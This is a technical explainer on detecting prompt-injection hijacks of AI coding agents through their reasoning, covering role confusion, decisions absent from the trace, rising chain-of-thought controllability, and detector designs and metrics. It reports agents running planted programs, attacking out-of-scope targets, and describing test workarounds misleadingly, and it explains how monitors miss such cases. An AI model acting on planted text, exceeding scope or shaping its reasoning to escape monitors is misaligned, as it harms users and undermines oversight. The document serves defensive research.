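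To measure that gap, researchers would need to score both the reasoning and the reply in the same runs, counting only those in which the agent had read the planted text. They could do this today with an open-weight coding agent. For hosted models, Dziemian and colleagues hope to test monitoring in a later competition on both raw reasoning and the summaries that providers supply.

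## Why a hijacked agent's reasoning can look normal

An investigator who has a hijacked agent's full reasoning may still find nothing odd in it. The planted step may fit the task so well that accepting it looks like ordinary engineering. The model may have mistaken the planted text for the user's words, or chosen the action without stating the decision. The attacker may also have written the text to avoid drawing attention. Several of these causes can occur in one run, but each leaves different evidence for a defender.

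### A planted step that fits the task

For the AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief*, published in July 2026, Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov tampered with a copy of an open-source library and asked Claude Code and Codex to test its security. Both agents concluded that running the attacker's program was part of the security review, and they ran it without asking the user. The automatic checks that decide when a person must approve a command did not stop them.

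The attack worked with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, although the researchers developed it only for Sonnet 4.6. They report repeated successes but no success rate, so the demonstration shows such a hijack is possible but not how often it would happen.

Running programs is a normal part of a security review, so an agent in this position has no conflicting goals to write about. The calendar episode is easier to interpret because the planted web address has nothing to do with the date test. If the planted line had been about date formats, the agent might have written "The guide asks for this setting, so I'll add it with the fix". A careful agent would write the same thing about a genuine project rule.

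Some of the runs did contain a warning sign. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes noticed that certain files did not belong to the original library, and Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes noticed that two files did not match as they should, but both ran the program anyway. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes similar behavior in a different kind of test, simulated cybersecurity tasks set by the UK's AI Security Institute. In a set of runs likely to go wrong, Astra always considered in its reasoning what was in scope, but it still often attacked targets outside that scope. When an agent raises a doubt and then drops it, it is therefore worth checking the next tool call, even if the rest of the trace is calm and competent.

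Even when the agent raises no doubt, a defender can trace where the step came from. The user asked for a review and never mentioned this program, and the defender can find in the log which file introduced it. Steps that came from a file rather than the user are worth checking, but they don't prove a hijacking, because agents also take many legitimate steps from project files.

AI Now Institute concludes that no agent able to run arbitrary code should read untrusted material. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI agrees that agents cannot reliably tell text from instructions, but does not think this rules out using AI for defence. He blames set-ups that combine untrusted data, command execution and a sensitive environment, protected only by a classifier. Both positions imply that defenders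 should limit what the agent can do and not rely on its reasoning to reveal an attack.

### When the model mistakes who is speaking

Role labels mark whether text came from the user, a tool or the model's own earlier output. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) argues that models infer the source of a text mostly from how it sounds, which can override the label. The paper calls the resulting mistake role confusion.

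To measure it, they built role probes, which estimate from a model's activations which role the model assigns to each token. A probe trained on real conversations might learn to recognise the style of the text instead of its role label, because the two always go together in that data. Text under the user label, for example, sounds like a user.

Ye and colleagues avoided this by taking passages of ordinary web text and putting each one under all five labels in turn: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. They then trained the probe to identify the label from the activations. Because the words were identical in all five versions, the probe could learn only what the label itself does to the activations. For the user role, the score of a token *t* is

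$$\text{Userness}(t) = P(\text{user} \mid h_t)$$

where *h_t* is the model's activation at that token. The same probe gives a score for each of the other roles.

The researchers first applied the probe to a conversation about gardening, using the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. With the correct labels, the probe gave the model's reasoning passages an average 85% probability of being reasoning. That figure was 83% when the researchers removed all the labels and 85% when they put the whole conversation under the user label, where the same passages scored only 2% for the user role. The probe had never learned anything about style, so the model must represent text that sounds like reasoning in much the same way as text labeled as reasoning.

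A second test is closer to what happens when an agent opens a file. In 200 real conversations, the researchers moved user-style text under the tool label and measured its Userness in four open-weight models. If the label alone determined Userness, the score would have fallen to about zero. It stayed between 76% and 88%, and the score for the tool role never exceeded 20%.

They then tested whether this confusion predicts hijacking. An agent had to summarise a web page that also contained a request to upload a secret file. The request stayed the same while its surroundings varied, and the researchers measured the request's Userness before the agent wrote anything. Over 1,000 attempts, attack success rose almost steadily with Userness, from 2% in the lowest-scoring group to 70% in the highest.

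The surrounding text might also have made the request more persuasive for reasons unrelated to roles. Higher Userness predicted success even when the researchers controlled for what that text claimed about the source, so the agent probably wasn't just responding to that claim. Changing the activations directly would be a stronger test of whether Userness causes the attacks to succeed. The four models are also fairly small (20 to 120 billion parameters), so the percentages may not hold for the largest coding agents.

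Because of role confusion, an agent can sincerely misstate the source of an instruction. If the calendar agent writes "The user also wants this address in the configuration file", the model may be representing the planted line as a request from the user. If the planted text resembles the model's own reasoning, the agent may present the attacker's instruction as its own earlier plan. A reader who looks for signs of deceit in the trace will find none, because the agent is not trying to deceive anyone.

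Such a trace can also mislead a detector. In the banking run where the agent mistook a planted instruction for a note from the user and then redirected the payment, Jia and colleagues showed the first half of the reasoning to two weaker detectors, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-v4-flash without reasoning. Both gave it the lowest possible score, even though the researchers had told them what the injected instruction was.

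The log is free of this confusion because it holds the user's request and the label under which each piece of text arrived. An investigator can therefore check whether the user made the request attributed to her in the trace. An operator with access to the activations might also compare the role measured by a probe with the role on the label, and raise an alarm about a mismatch before the agent writes anything. Ye and colleagues suggest this as future work. Customers of hosted models could not do it themselves because they cannot read the activations.

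Training a model to distrust suspicious text may help with known attacks, but Ye and colleagues argue that it would also make the model's reasoning trace a worse explanation of its actions. A model that cannot tell its own reasoning from an imitation would have to be suspicious of both, so it would follow its own reasoning less consistently. They infer this from their theory and did not test it.

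### Decisions that never reach the text

The banking run in which the agent changed the password is the best-documented case of a decision that the reasoning text does not show. In the first half of its reasoning, the agent looked for a bill and decided that the user's message was unclear, without mentioning a password or the planted text. Yet it changed the password in the original run and in all four continuations that Jia and colleagues started from the halfway point.

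All six detectors that read this half of the reasoning gave a score near zero, and the text contained no clue about a password that they could have missed. Judges that saw the tool calls from the four continuations rated it almost certain that the agent was following a planted instruction.

Four continuations are too few to prove that the first half had settled the outcome. If the chance of compliance had been one half, all four would still have complied about 6% of the time. The researchers also picked this example from more than a hundred banking runs cut in the same way. The case does show that an agent can already be likely to comply with an injection while its reasoning contains nothing a reader could quote as evidence of a hijack.

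How often a hijacked agent's reasoning looks normal depends on who reads it and how early. Jia and colleagues looked for partial traces that detectors had scored as unlikely to lead to compliance, even though the outcome seemed fixed because the run and all four continuations complied.

| Detectors | Reasoning they had seen | Tasks | Fixed outcomes that both detectors missed | Missed traces that never mention the injection |
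|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two weaker models | First 50% | Banking | 9 | 2 |
| Two stronger models | First 30% | Banking | 6 | 3 |
| Two stronger models | First 30% | Slack | 9 | 6 |

When the weaker detectors missed an injection, they had usually failed to interpret evidence that was in the text. The stronger detectors read an earlier part of the trace, and in 9 of their 15 misses that text did not mention the injection at all. These figures don't show how often agents follow an injection without mentioning it, because the sample is small and an agent that hasn't mentioned the injection 30% of the way through the trace may do so later.

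In the silent half of the password run, the agent lost track of the user's task before it turned to the planted one, which a defender could use as a warning sign. In the calendar episode, the programmer plainly asked the agent to fix a failing test, so if it starts to wonder what she really wants, its next call deserves a closer look. Nobody has tested whether losing track of the task in this way predicts hijacking, and agents also get confused without any attack.

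### Text written to escape notice

An attacker who expects someone to check the agent's work can write the planted text to account for that check. Illendula and colleagues reported that agents followed planted text in some of their tests and often did not disclose it in their final answers. Their count of runs without disclosure includes failed attacks and covers only final answers, so it does not show how often the reasoning also left out the planted text.

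Asking the model directly is also unreliable. When Khlaaf and Milanov asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 whether the tampered library contained any prompt injections, neither model found them. An attacker can also run this check before releasing the text, since anyone can buy access to the same models.

An attacker who influences what the agent writes cannot change what the harness has already recorded, as long as the log is stored where the hijacked agent could not alter it. The exact tool output still contains the planted text, and the exact arguments of each call still show what the agent did. An investigator who suspects that someone has shaped a trace should therefore start from those records and give little weight to the agent's account.

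### Less evidence in the reasoning of newer models

Some newer models write less that a detector can use, even when an attacker does nothing to cause this. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it announced that the model had lower monitorability than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well a detector can work out what a model has done from the available material. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

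To measure this, OpenAI had Astra perform tasks and then asked GPT-5.6 Sol questions about what Astra had done, such as whether it had cheated on a coding problem. Sol saw only the reasoning, only the actions, or everything. When it saw only the reasoning, Sol did worse at answering questions about Astra's runs than about its own at most reasoning lengths.

Most of the difference arose because Astra wrote shorter reasoning, and more often wrote almost none, so the evidence was missing. In three of the test environments, the difference largely disappeared when OpenAI compared longer traces of equal length. It remained in two others, where something OpenAI had added to the task changed Astra's answers, but the reasoning justified them on grounds that looked unrelated to the addition. A hijacked coding agent could write a similar trace if a planted line prompted an edit and the reasoning gave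 only an engineering reason for it.

In coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, Astra often described its workaround as normal modular code, while Sol more openly described bypassing the constraint. OpenAI does not regard Astra's wording as necessarily deliberate, but it can mislead a reader either way.

Astra can also do much more without any written reasoning. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task it can complete this way may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI has seen no evidence that Astra can hide the reasoning a task needs inside ordinary, unrelated text, so it infers that the risk of evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. This is limited reassurance here, because many injected instructions, such as adding one line to a configuration file, need little or no reasoning.

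These results are only indirect evidence about hijacking. The environments OpenAI discusses by name test for things like cheating, destructive actions and influence on medical answers, not prompt injection. OpenAI also stresses that its findings about evading detectors come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade them.

Astra resisted prompt injection better than its predecessor, Sol. In OpenAI's automated tests, it resisted indirect attacks 99.79% of the time, up from 96.23% for Sol. The security firm Gray Swan estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra with safeguards on, compared with 27.0% against Sol. A team that switches from Sol to Astra should expect fewer hijacks, but it may learn less from the reasoning when one happens.

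### Whether a model can control what its reasoning shows

A model might write little reasoning because it needs little, or because it can control what it writes. Before Astra, the evidence on the second possibility was reassuring, because models seemed to have little such control. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks that pair a problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as avoiding certain words or using only lowercase letters. A model's controllability, the share of its traces that obey the instruction, ranged from 0.1% to 15.4% across 13 reasoning models. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it.

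Longer reasoning is harder to control, so OpenAI compared traces of similar length when it evaluated Astra. Among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking obeyed the instruction in 1.7%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%. In one example, OpenAI asked Astra a history question and told it to think about anything else. Astra filled its reasoning with a description of a sunlit desk and then answered correctly, so the trace showed nothing about how it reached its answer.

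OpenAI does not yet know why controllability rose. It found that controllability increased especially during reinforcement learning, when a model practises tasks and receives rewards. In an earlier experiment on a small open-weight model, controllability had fallen more than tenfold during such training. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not cause the increase by rewarding or penalising the reasoning text directly.

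OpenAI is also confident that Astra's architecture is not responsible. Astra uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly. Fortune (2026) reports that this choice alarmed several safety experts, mainly because other companies might copy and extend it until a model's reasoning became completely opaque. Their concern is about future models, so it is compatible with OpenAI's account of Astra.

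A high controllability score means that a model can control what it writes in its reasoning, but not that it tends to do so when hijacked. In the hijacks described so far, the agent did not appear to be trying to hide anything, and mostly seemed to believe that it was doing its job. Controllability would matter more if planted text could direct what the agent writes in its reasoning. CoT-Control does not test this, because its instructions come from the user, whom the model is supposed to obey.

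### Short reasoning and mismatched actions as warnings

Missing or unusually short reasoning is only weak evidence of a hijack, because Astra often writes little on harmless tasks too. Suppose, for illustration, that one run in 1,000 is a hijack, and that 40% of hijacked runs and 20% of clean ones have very short reasoning. A short trace then raises the probability of a hijack only from 0.1% to 0.2%. It does give a detector less to work with, though, so an action that follows a short trace needs more checking by other means.

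In the tests by Jia and colleagues, however, complying agents tended to reason longer than resisting ones. Given two runs from the same starting point, one complying and one resisting, a detector that picked the run with the longer reasoning as the hijack would have been right 63% of the time. A team that wants to use length should therefore first rule out that the provider hid the reasoning, then compare each trace with what the same agent normally writes at a similar step and investigate any that are unusually short or long.

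The other reply is that a mismatch between plan and action is visible even when the decision is not. This works well for the password run, where the agent was looking for a bill and then changed a password. When Jia and colleagues showed GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8 the calls agents actually made, both models separated complying from resisting runs almost perfectly, with an AUC between 0.97 and 1.00. OpenAI similarly found that a detector given only actions did better on Astra than on Sol, although OpenAI attributes part of that gain to the detector's mistakes about Sol.

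But comparing the plan with the action fails when the agent mistakes the planted step for something the user wants, because it then plans the step and carries it out. In the AI Now demonstration, the agents decided to run the program as part of the review and then ran it, so plan and action agreed. The mismatch is between the action and the user's request, and an investigator can find it only by going back to that request. Even the request may not reveal the mismatch if it is broad. A security review, for example, could justify running almost any program, so the investigator also has to check what the program did and who put it there.

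## Building a detector that reads the reasoning

A busy coding agent produces too many traces for people to read them all. A detector is a program, usually another language model, that reads the record of a run and scores how likely it is that the agent has been hijacked, often while the agent is still working. Its designer has to choose what input it gets, what question it answers, when it runs, which model it uses and what happens when it raises an alarm.

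### AlignmentCheck

Meta released AlignmentCheck in April 2025 as an experimental part of a larger set of security tools. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) describe it in *LlamaFirewall* as, to their knowledge, the first open-source tool that audits an agent's reasoning in real time to catch injections. After each step, a language model receives the user's original request, the earlier steps (cut to a fixed length) and the latest action with the reasoning behind it. It does not receive the tool outputs.

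The prompt is few-shot, meaning that it includes worked examples, in this case three pairs that each show two possible actions for one request. In one pair, the request is to summarise news about renewable energy, and searching for news is acceptable but opening the user's private notes is not. The model must describe the agent's reasoning, decide whether the action pursues an unintended goal, and then answer true or false. The instructions favour letting the agent continue, because they count an action as acceptable if it is loosely related to the request, if it has no effect, or if the model is in doubt.

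Under these rules, AlignmentCheck should flag the calendar agent's edit to the configuration file, because the address is unrelated to the date test and the edit has an effect. It should allow the changelog entry, and would probably also allow a planted step that suits the task, such as the attacker's program in the AI Now Institute's security review. Meta's *AlignmentCheck*, the tool's documentation, presents the comparison with the user's goal as a way to catch injections written for one application, which are harder to recognise than stock attack phrases.

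Meta's own benchmark had 600 scenarios in simulated applications such as email and messaging, and half of them included an attack. With either of two large Llama models as the judge, AlignmentCheck caught over 80% of the hijacks and raised false alarms in under 4% of the clean scenarios. Chennabasappa and colleagues also tested it on recorded AgentDojo runs from ten models, both alone and together with PromptGuard 2, a small classifier that scans incoming text for known styles of attack.

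| Protection | Attack success rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.5% | 47.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% | 43.1% |
| Both | 1.75% | 42.7% |

With AlignmentCheck, the agents therefore lost about a tenth of the tasks they would have completed. This figure depends on the scoring, which counted a completed task as lost if the detector raised a false alarm at any step. A system that blocks one call and lets the agent continue could lose fewer tasks.

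These are historical figures from 2025 detectors and older agents. They are also weak evidence that reading the reasoning helps. In the paper's example AgentDojo run, the agent's messages contain tool calls but no reasoning text, so AlignmentCheck detected the suspicious step from the calls alone.

### What the detector sees

Meta included the reasoning because agents often state their intentions, such as transferring money because a website told them to. Anthropic made the opposite choice for the classifier that approves actions in Claude Code's auto mode. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier is "reasoning-blind by design" and sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic is concerned that an agent could persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. If the calendar agent wrongly believed that the programmer wanted the address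 in the configuration file, it would say so in its reasoning, and a classifier that believed it would allow the edit.

Codex has a comparable reviewer. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer receives user messages, the agent's visible progress updates, relevant tool calls with their outputs, and the proposed action, but not the agent's hidden reasoning.

| Detector | User's request | Agent's reasoning | Tool outputs |
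|---|---|---|---|
| AlignmentCheck | Yes | Yes | No |
| Claude Code's classifier | Yes | No | No |
| Codex's reviewer | Yes | No | Yes |

A detector that reads tool outputs could trace the address back to the contributors' guide, but it could also be misled by text an attacker has influenced. Anthropic accepts that its classifier cannot tell where a value came from, reasoning that sending secrets to an outside address goes against the user's wishes whatever prompted it.

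Anthropic tested other combinations on cases where the agent had exceeded what the user authorised. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the classifier worse. When shown only tool calls, the classifier missed the fewest cases but blocked actions that the user had plainly requested. The test cases came from overeager agents rather than hijacked ones, so the results don't settle whether reasoning helps catch an injection.

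Reviewers that never see the reasoning can still stop attacks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports tests the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs, with 72 injection scenarios and ten attempts at each. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 19.03% of attempts succeeded with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. Some of that improvement may come from the sandbox, which full access removes. No attempt succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it. Because so few attempts succeeded without auto mode, the test provides little evidence of how much Claude Code's classifier contributed.

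Both companies regard reading the reasoning as a separate safeguard. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a model hiding its intent could write a harmless-looking approval request or act inside the sandbox, which the reviewer does not check. A team can get the benefits of both designs by running one detector on the request and the calls and another on the reasoning, and following up an alarm from either. Keeping the detectors separate prevents the agent's justification from influencing the verdict on the call.

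### What question it answers

Jia and colleagues also compared several detectors on identical partial traces, cut at 30%, 50% and 70% of the reasoning as in their reruns. Each detector read the injected instruction and the reasoning up to the cut, then scored from 0 to 100 how likely the agent was to carry out the instruction.

Their score is a form of AUC that compares only runs starting from the same exposure point. It is the probability that a detector ranks a random hijacked run above a random clean one, where 0.5 is chance. They also used the reruns to estimate the best score any detector could get from the same text.

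DeepSeek-v4-flash, with its reasoning switched off, did badly when asked the direct question. On the banking tasks, it scored 0.53 at the first cut, when the best achievable score was 0.78. The researchers then had it write a sentence or two about which tool the agent would call next, and with what arguments, before giving a number. Its shortfall across the three cuts shrank from 0.22–0.25 to 0.08–0.11, but the remaining shortfall was still statistically significant.

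For the calendar agent, the better prompt would be "Which file will the agent edit next, and what will it put there?", followed by the request for a score. This adds a few sentences of output, but it also leaves a prediction in the log that an investigator can check against the agent's actual call.

A deployed detector will not have the injected instruction in advance, so it has to do something closer to what AlignmentCheck does, which is to check whether the next step serves the user's request. This task is harder than the one in the experiment. However, the experimental detectors that read the reasoning were not given the user's request, which would have helped them.

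### Simulating the next calls

The harness can also get its prediction from the agent itself. Jia and colleagues call this a lookahead monitor, and it works as follows:

1. Pause the agent partway through its reasoning and copy its context, including the unfinished reasoning.
2. Let the copy continue several times, with fresh randomness each time. The researchers used four continuations.
3. Record the tool calls that each continuation makes.
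4. Show a judge model the user's request, the tool output that contains the planted text, and the calls from one continuation. Ask how likely it is, from 0 to 100, that those calls follow a planted instruction.
5. Repeat this for every continuation and average the scores.

If *J(c_i)* is the judge's score for the calls in continuation *i*, the detector's score after *k* continuations is

$$L = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} J(c_i)$$

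Suppose the harness pauses the calendar agent just after it has read the guide, and two of the four continuations add the address. If the judge scores the four continuations 95, 90, 10 and 5, the average is 50. This average is evidence that the agent may be about to make a suspicious call, though it has not yet made one.

With GPT-5 as the judge, lookahead came within 0.01 to 0.04 of the best achievable score and was not significantly below it in any of nine comparisons, even though the judge was not told which instruction the attacker had planted. However, the judge scored the same continuations that the researchers had used to estimate the best achievable score, so a judge that recognised every planted call would match that estimate almost automatically. The result therefore shows mainly that GPT-5 can recognise planted calls. Jia and colleagues have not yet tested lookahead on a live agent.

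Each check requires *k* continuations of the agent and *k* calls to the judge, compared with one call for a detector that reads the reasoning. A single continuation already scored 0.70 to 0.77 at the first cut, but a small sample can miss an agent that complies only occasionally. If the chance of compliance is one in ten, the agent will resist in all four continuations about 66% of the time (0.9⁴), and the detector will flag nothing.

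Simulating more than the current turn requires a sandbox, because the harness has to run the calls to see what the agent does next. A repository is easy to copy, but commands that reach a shared database or an outside service are much harder to simulate safely. The researchers also tried judging only the calls in the current turn, which needs no sandbox, but that version did significantly worse in three of nine comparisons. In the calendar episode, it would fail right after the guide, because the next call only opens the date parser.

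A live version also has to keep track of old tool outputs. Jia and colleagues gave the judge the output that contained the injection, but a judge given only the calendar agent's newest output might get the date parser and not the guide. The harness must also be able to resume the agent from unfinished reasoning, which many hosted models do not allow.

### When to run a check

A probe, which reads the agent's internal activations, can run before the agent has written anything. Dong and colleagues trained probes to predict whether the latest tool output contained an injection, regardless of what the agent did next. Across eight open-weight models, the best probes had an AUC between 0.93 and 0.98 on attacks, tasks and agent instructions that were not in their training data.

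Some of that success may have little to do with the injection. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, used the same training method and found that they could score 0.91 to 0.98 without the model's activations, using only seven numbers describing the position in the conversation and the length of the text. When they ran the probes on clean versions of the attacked runs, stopped at the same moment, the probes falsely flagged a median of 80% of them.

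Adding such clean versions and harmless look-alikes to the training data cut this figure to 17%. The same data also improved a filter that reads only text. In applications absent from their training data, the retrained probes had a false-alarm figure of 6%, but they flagged only 58% of attacks written as plain text, compared with 95% for the original probes.

None of these tests covered coding, and probes may work less well on repositories. Even after retraining, the probes flagged 33% of harmless instructions addressed to human readers in familiar applications, and a contributors' guide consists largely of such instructions. Kale and Vishwanath therefore treat a probe as a first filter that takes little compute, used to select which tool outputs should get a slower check.

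Predicting whether the agent will comply is harder than detecting exposure. Neither the probes that Jia and colleagues trained nor classifiers that use word frequencies consistently gave the earlier warning. At the 30% cut, the probe scored higher on Qwen3-8B's banking runs (0.77 against 0.64), about the same on its Slack runs and slightly lower on Qwen3-14B's banking runs. Both kinds of classifier need training runs, while a language model can judge a trace from a prompt alone.

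How early a language model can give a useful warning depends on the task. On Slack, where the reasoning typically runs to 834 tokens, the stronger detectors scored 0.77 to 0.78 after reading 256. On banking, where it typically runs to 1,432 tokens, every detector that read the reasoning scored between 0.56 and 0.62 after 512, and the stronger ones needed 1,024 to reach 0.81. A team that used the Slack results to choose how many tokens to read before checking for a hijack would get almost no warning on the banking tasks.

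The table shows what each kind of detector could determine at three points in the calendar episode, assuming the agent eventually adds the address.

| Detector | The guide has just arrived | The agent is reasoning after opening the parser | The agent requests the configuration edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure probe | Planted text has probably arrived | Little, since the newest output is the parser | Little |
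| Reasoning detector | Nothing, since there is no new reasoning | The plan to add the address, if the agent has written it | The plan and the edit |
| Lookahead | A rough chance of the edit, if the simulation runs past the repair | A better estimate, with fewer steps to simulate | Nothing to add, since the real call is available |
| Action-only classifier | Nothing | Nothing, since the agent has only run tests and read files | The edit, with no matching request from the programmer |

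At the second point, a sentence such as "the address goes in the configuration file" would let a reasoning detector raise the alarm before the agent repairs the parser. If the agent writes nothing about the address, only lookahead can warn that early.

Jia and colleagues object that checking the actual call leaves no time to intervene. By then it is too late to change the agent's reasoning, but the harness can still hold the call until the check finishes. In Chennabasappa and colleagues' printed AgentDojo example, two checks took about 0.9 and 1.5 seconds. An early warning is worthwhile when the team wants to steer the agent back before it wastes work, or when the final check is too slow to run while the agent waits. Otherwise, a sensible default is to run the detector before every call that changes something.

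Commercial reviewers check less than that. OpenAI's Auto-review checks Codex's actions only when they need approval to go beyond what the sandbox and its rules allow. As Anthropic first described it, Claude Code's classifier skipped file edits inside the project because the user can inspect them later through version control. Neither would have reviewed the calendar agent's edit to a configuration file in its own project. Skipping such edits avoids a lot of checking, but a detector meant to catch hijacks should at least cover changes to configuration, build and agent-instruction files, because these can affect later runs.

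### Which model does the judging

The table below gives the scores from Jia and colleagues for Qwen3-8B's banking runs.

| Detector | At 30% of the reasoning | At 50% | At 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best achievable score | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash, reasoning off | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash, reasoning on | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
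| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Lookahead with GPT-5 as judge | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.89 |

Across all tasks and agents, the two weak detectors (GPT-4o and DeepSeek-v4-flash without reasoning) fell significantly short of the best achievable score in 15 of 15 cases. The three stronger detectors did so in 3 of 18, all at the halfway cut, but they did not necessarily match the best achievable score in the other 15. On banking, GPT-5 scored 0.67 against a best achievable 0.78, but the gap was not significant because the comparison covered only 33 starting states. The researchers also added the stronger detectors after seeing the weak ones fail, so the contrast needs repeating on new data.

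Turning on DeepSeek-v4-flash's reasoning raised its score at the first cut from 0.53 to 0.74, above GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8. This result comes from one model on one set of tasks, but it suggests trying a detector with reasoning turned on before paying for a larger model.

Lookahead depends just as heavily on the judge:

| Lookahead judge | Shortfall from the best achievable score | Significantly short |
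|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.01 to 0.04 | 0 of 9 cases |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −0.03 to 0.06 | 1 of 9 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 0.03 to 0.23 | 6 of 9 |
| GPT-4o | 0.17 to 0.38 | 9 of 9 |

The shortfall can be negative because the best achievable score is estimated from only four continuations. GPT-4o did badly because it could not tell planted calls from requested ones. When the researchers told it the injected instruction, its shortfall dropped to between 0 and 0.06. It was also given the instruction when it read the reasoning and still did poorly, so it found simulated calls much easier to interpret than unfinished reasoning.

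Larger judges also did better in Meta's tests. With small Llama models, AlignmentCheck blocked attacks on AgentDojo but also stopped much legitimate work. In one example from the paper, an agent had abandoned a shopping task to list apartments. The smallest model correctly labelled the agent compromised, but its explanation was about a search for product codes. A team testing a detector built on a small model should therefore read some of its explanations as well as count its correct verdicts.

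A cheap detector can still save money if a better one reviews its alarms. In Claude Code, a fast first stage gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. Only the actions it flags go to a second stage, which reasons before deciding. Anthropic measured the trade-off with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the classifier:

| Measurement | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, of 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
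| Attempts to send out data missed, of 1,000 synthetic ones | 1.8% | 5.7% |
| Overeager actions missed, of 52 real ones | 6.6% | 17% |

The second stage can only cancel alarms, so it reduces false alarms but increases misses. A team that copies this design should therefore set the first stage to raise alarms more readily than a stand-alone detector would. Anthropic later gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a repository is public. Anthropic reports that the classifier's miss rate on attacks supplied by the safety company Apollo Research fell from 12% to 7%.

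### What happens on an alarm

If a probe finds a suspicious tool output before the agent has acted, the harness can warn the agent. Claude Code adds such a warning to the agent's context. Dong and colleagues added their warning to the agent's reasoning only when their probe fired, so most clean steps were undisturbed. On difficult AgentDojo tasks, their method cut the attack success rate from 47.2% to 2.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 34.6% to zero for Qwen3.5-27B.

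When the agent requests a suspicious call, the harness has to allow it, refuse it or end the run. LlamaFirewall is designed to halt the agent. Claude Code and Codex instead refuse the call, return the reason and let the agent look for a safer way to finish, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry instead of ending the task. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex found an acceptable alternative after more than half of the refusals inside OpenAI.

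A hijacked agent might use the explanation to find another way to the same goal. OpenAI therefore tells Codex not to pursue the same outcome through a workaround, and interrupts the turn after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. Claude Code asks the user to step in after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, and ends the run if no user is available.

Refusing the calendar agent's edit would protect the configuration file and let the repair continue. But if the agent then reports only that the tests pass, the planted line stays in the guide for the next agent to read. The harness should notify the programmer of the refusal directly and save the detector's score with the exact text it evaluated.

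Sending every alarm to a person for approval is a weak safeguard. In an Anthropic study, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission prompts. They refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They were not working on their own projects, so they may have had less reason to be careful than real users. Still, this decline is a reason to interrupt people rarely and to show them the source of the suspicious step along with the command.

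## Testing whether the detector works

A detector can score well on a benchmark without using anything in the trace that bears on the agent's decision. It may have learned which situations are dangerous, or only that hijacked runs tend to be longer. Such a detector will do poorly when a team needs to know which of several similar runs was hijacked, and the usual overall score doesn't show this weakness.

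### Ranking risky situations instead of hijacked runs

That headline score is the pooled AUC, which compares every hijacked run with every resisting run in the test set and counts a tie as half. The within-state AUC, the form that Jia and colleagues used to compare detectors, counts only pairs that start from the same state. They link the two with an identity. If κ is the share of pairs whose two runs come from the same state, then

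$$\text{AUC}_{\text{pooled}} = \kappa\,\text{AUC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\kappa)\,\text{AUC}_{\text{between}}$$

where the last term is the AUC on pairs from different states.

An invented test set shows how this affects the score. It has two states with four runs each. The agent follows the planted line in three of the runs from state A and one of the runs from state B. A detector that ignores the reasoning scores every run from A at 80 and every run from B at 20.

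In six of the 16 pairs, both runs come from the same state and have the same score, so the within-state AUC is 0.5. In nine of the other ten, the hijacked run comes from A and the resisting run from B, so the between-state AUC is 0.9. The pooled AUC is 6/16 × 0.5 + 10/16 × 0.9 = 0.75, even though the detector's score depends only on the state and not on anything specific to the run.

Adding states makes the problem harder to see. With 50 states of each kind, the pooled AUC is still 0.75, but fewer than 1% of the pairs share a state. A detector that ranked every same-state pair correctly and ranked the rest at random would have a pooled AUC of only 0.504.

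Jia and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-4o when it had read 30% of Qwen3-8B's reasoning on the banking tasks. They also computed a state-mean AUC by replacing each run's score with the average score of its state.

| Detector | Pooled AUC | State-mean AUC | Within-state AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash, reasoning on | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.74 |

GPT-4o did better after the averaging, so the differences in its scores between runs of the same state were mostly noise. It was ranking states by risk rather than identifying which runs were hijacked. The same averaging lowered DeepSeek's performance by 0.12 because it removed real information about individual runs. All these runs came from states where some runs ended in a hijack and others didn't. An ordinary test set also includes states that always or never end in a hijack, so a detector that ranks states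 by risk would probably look even better there.

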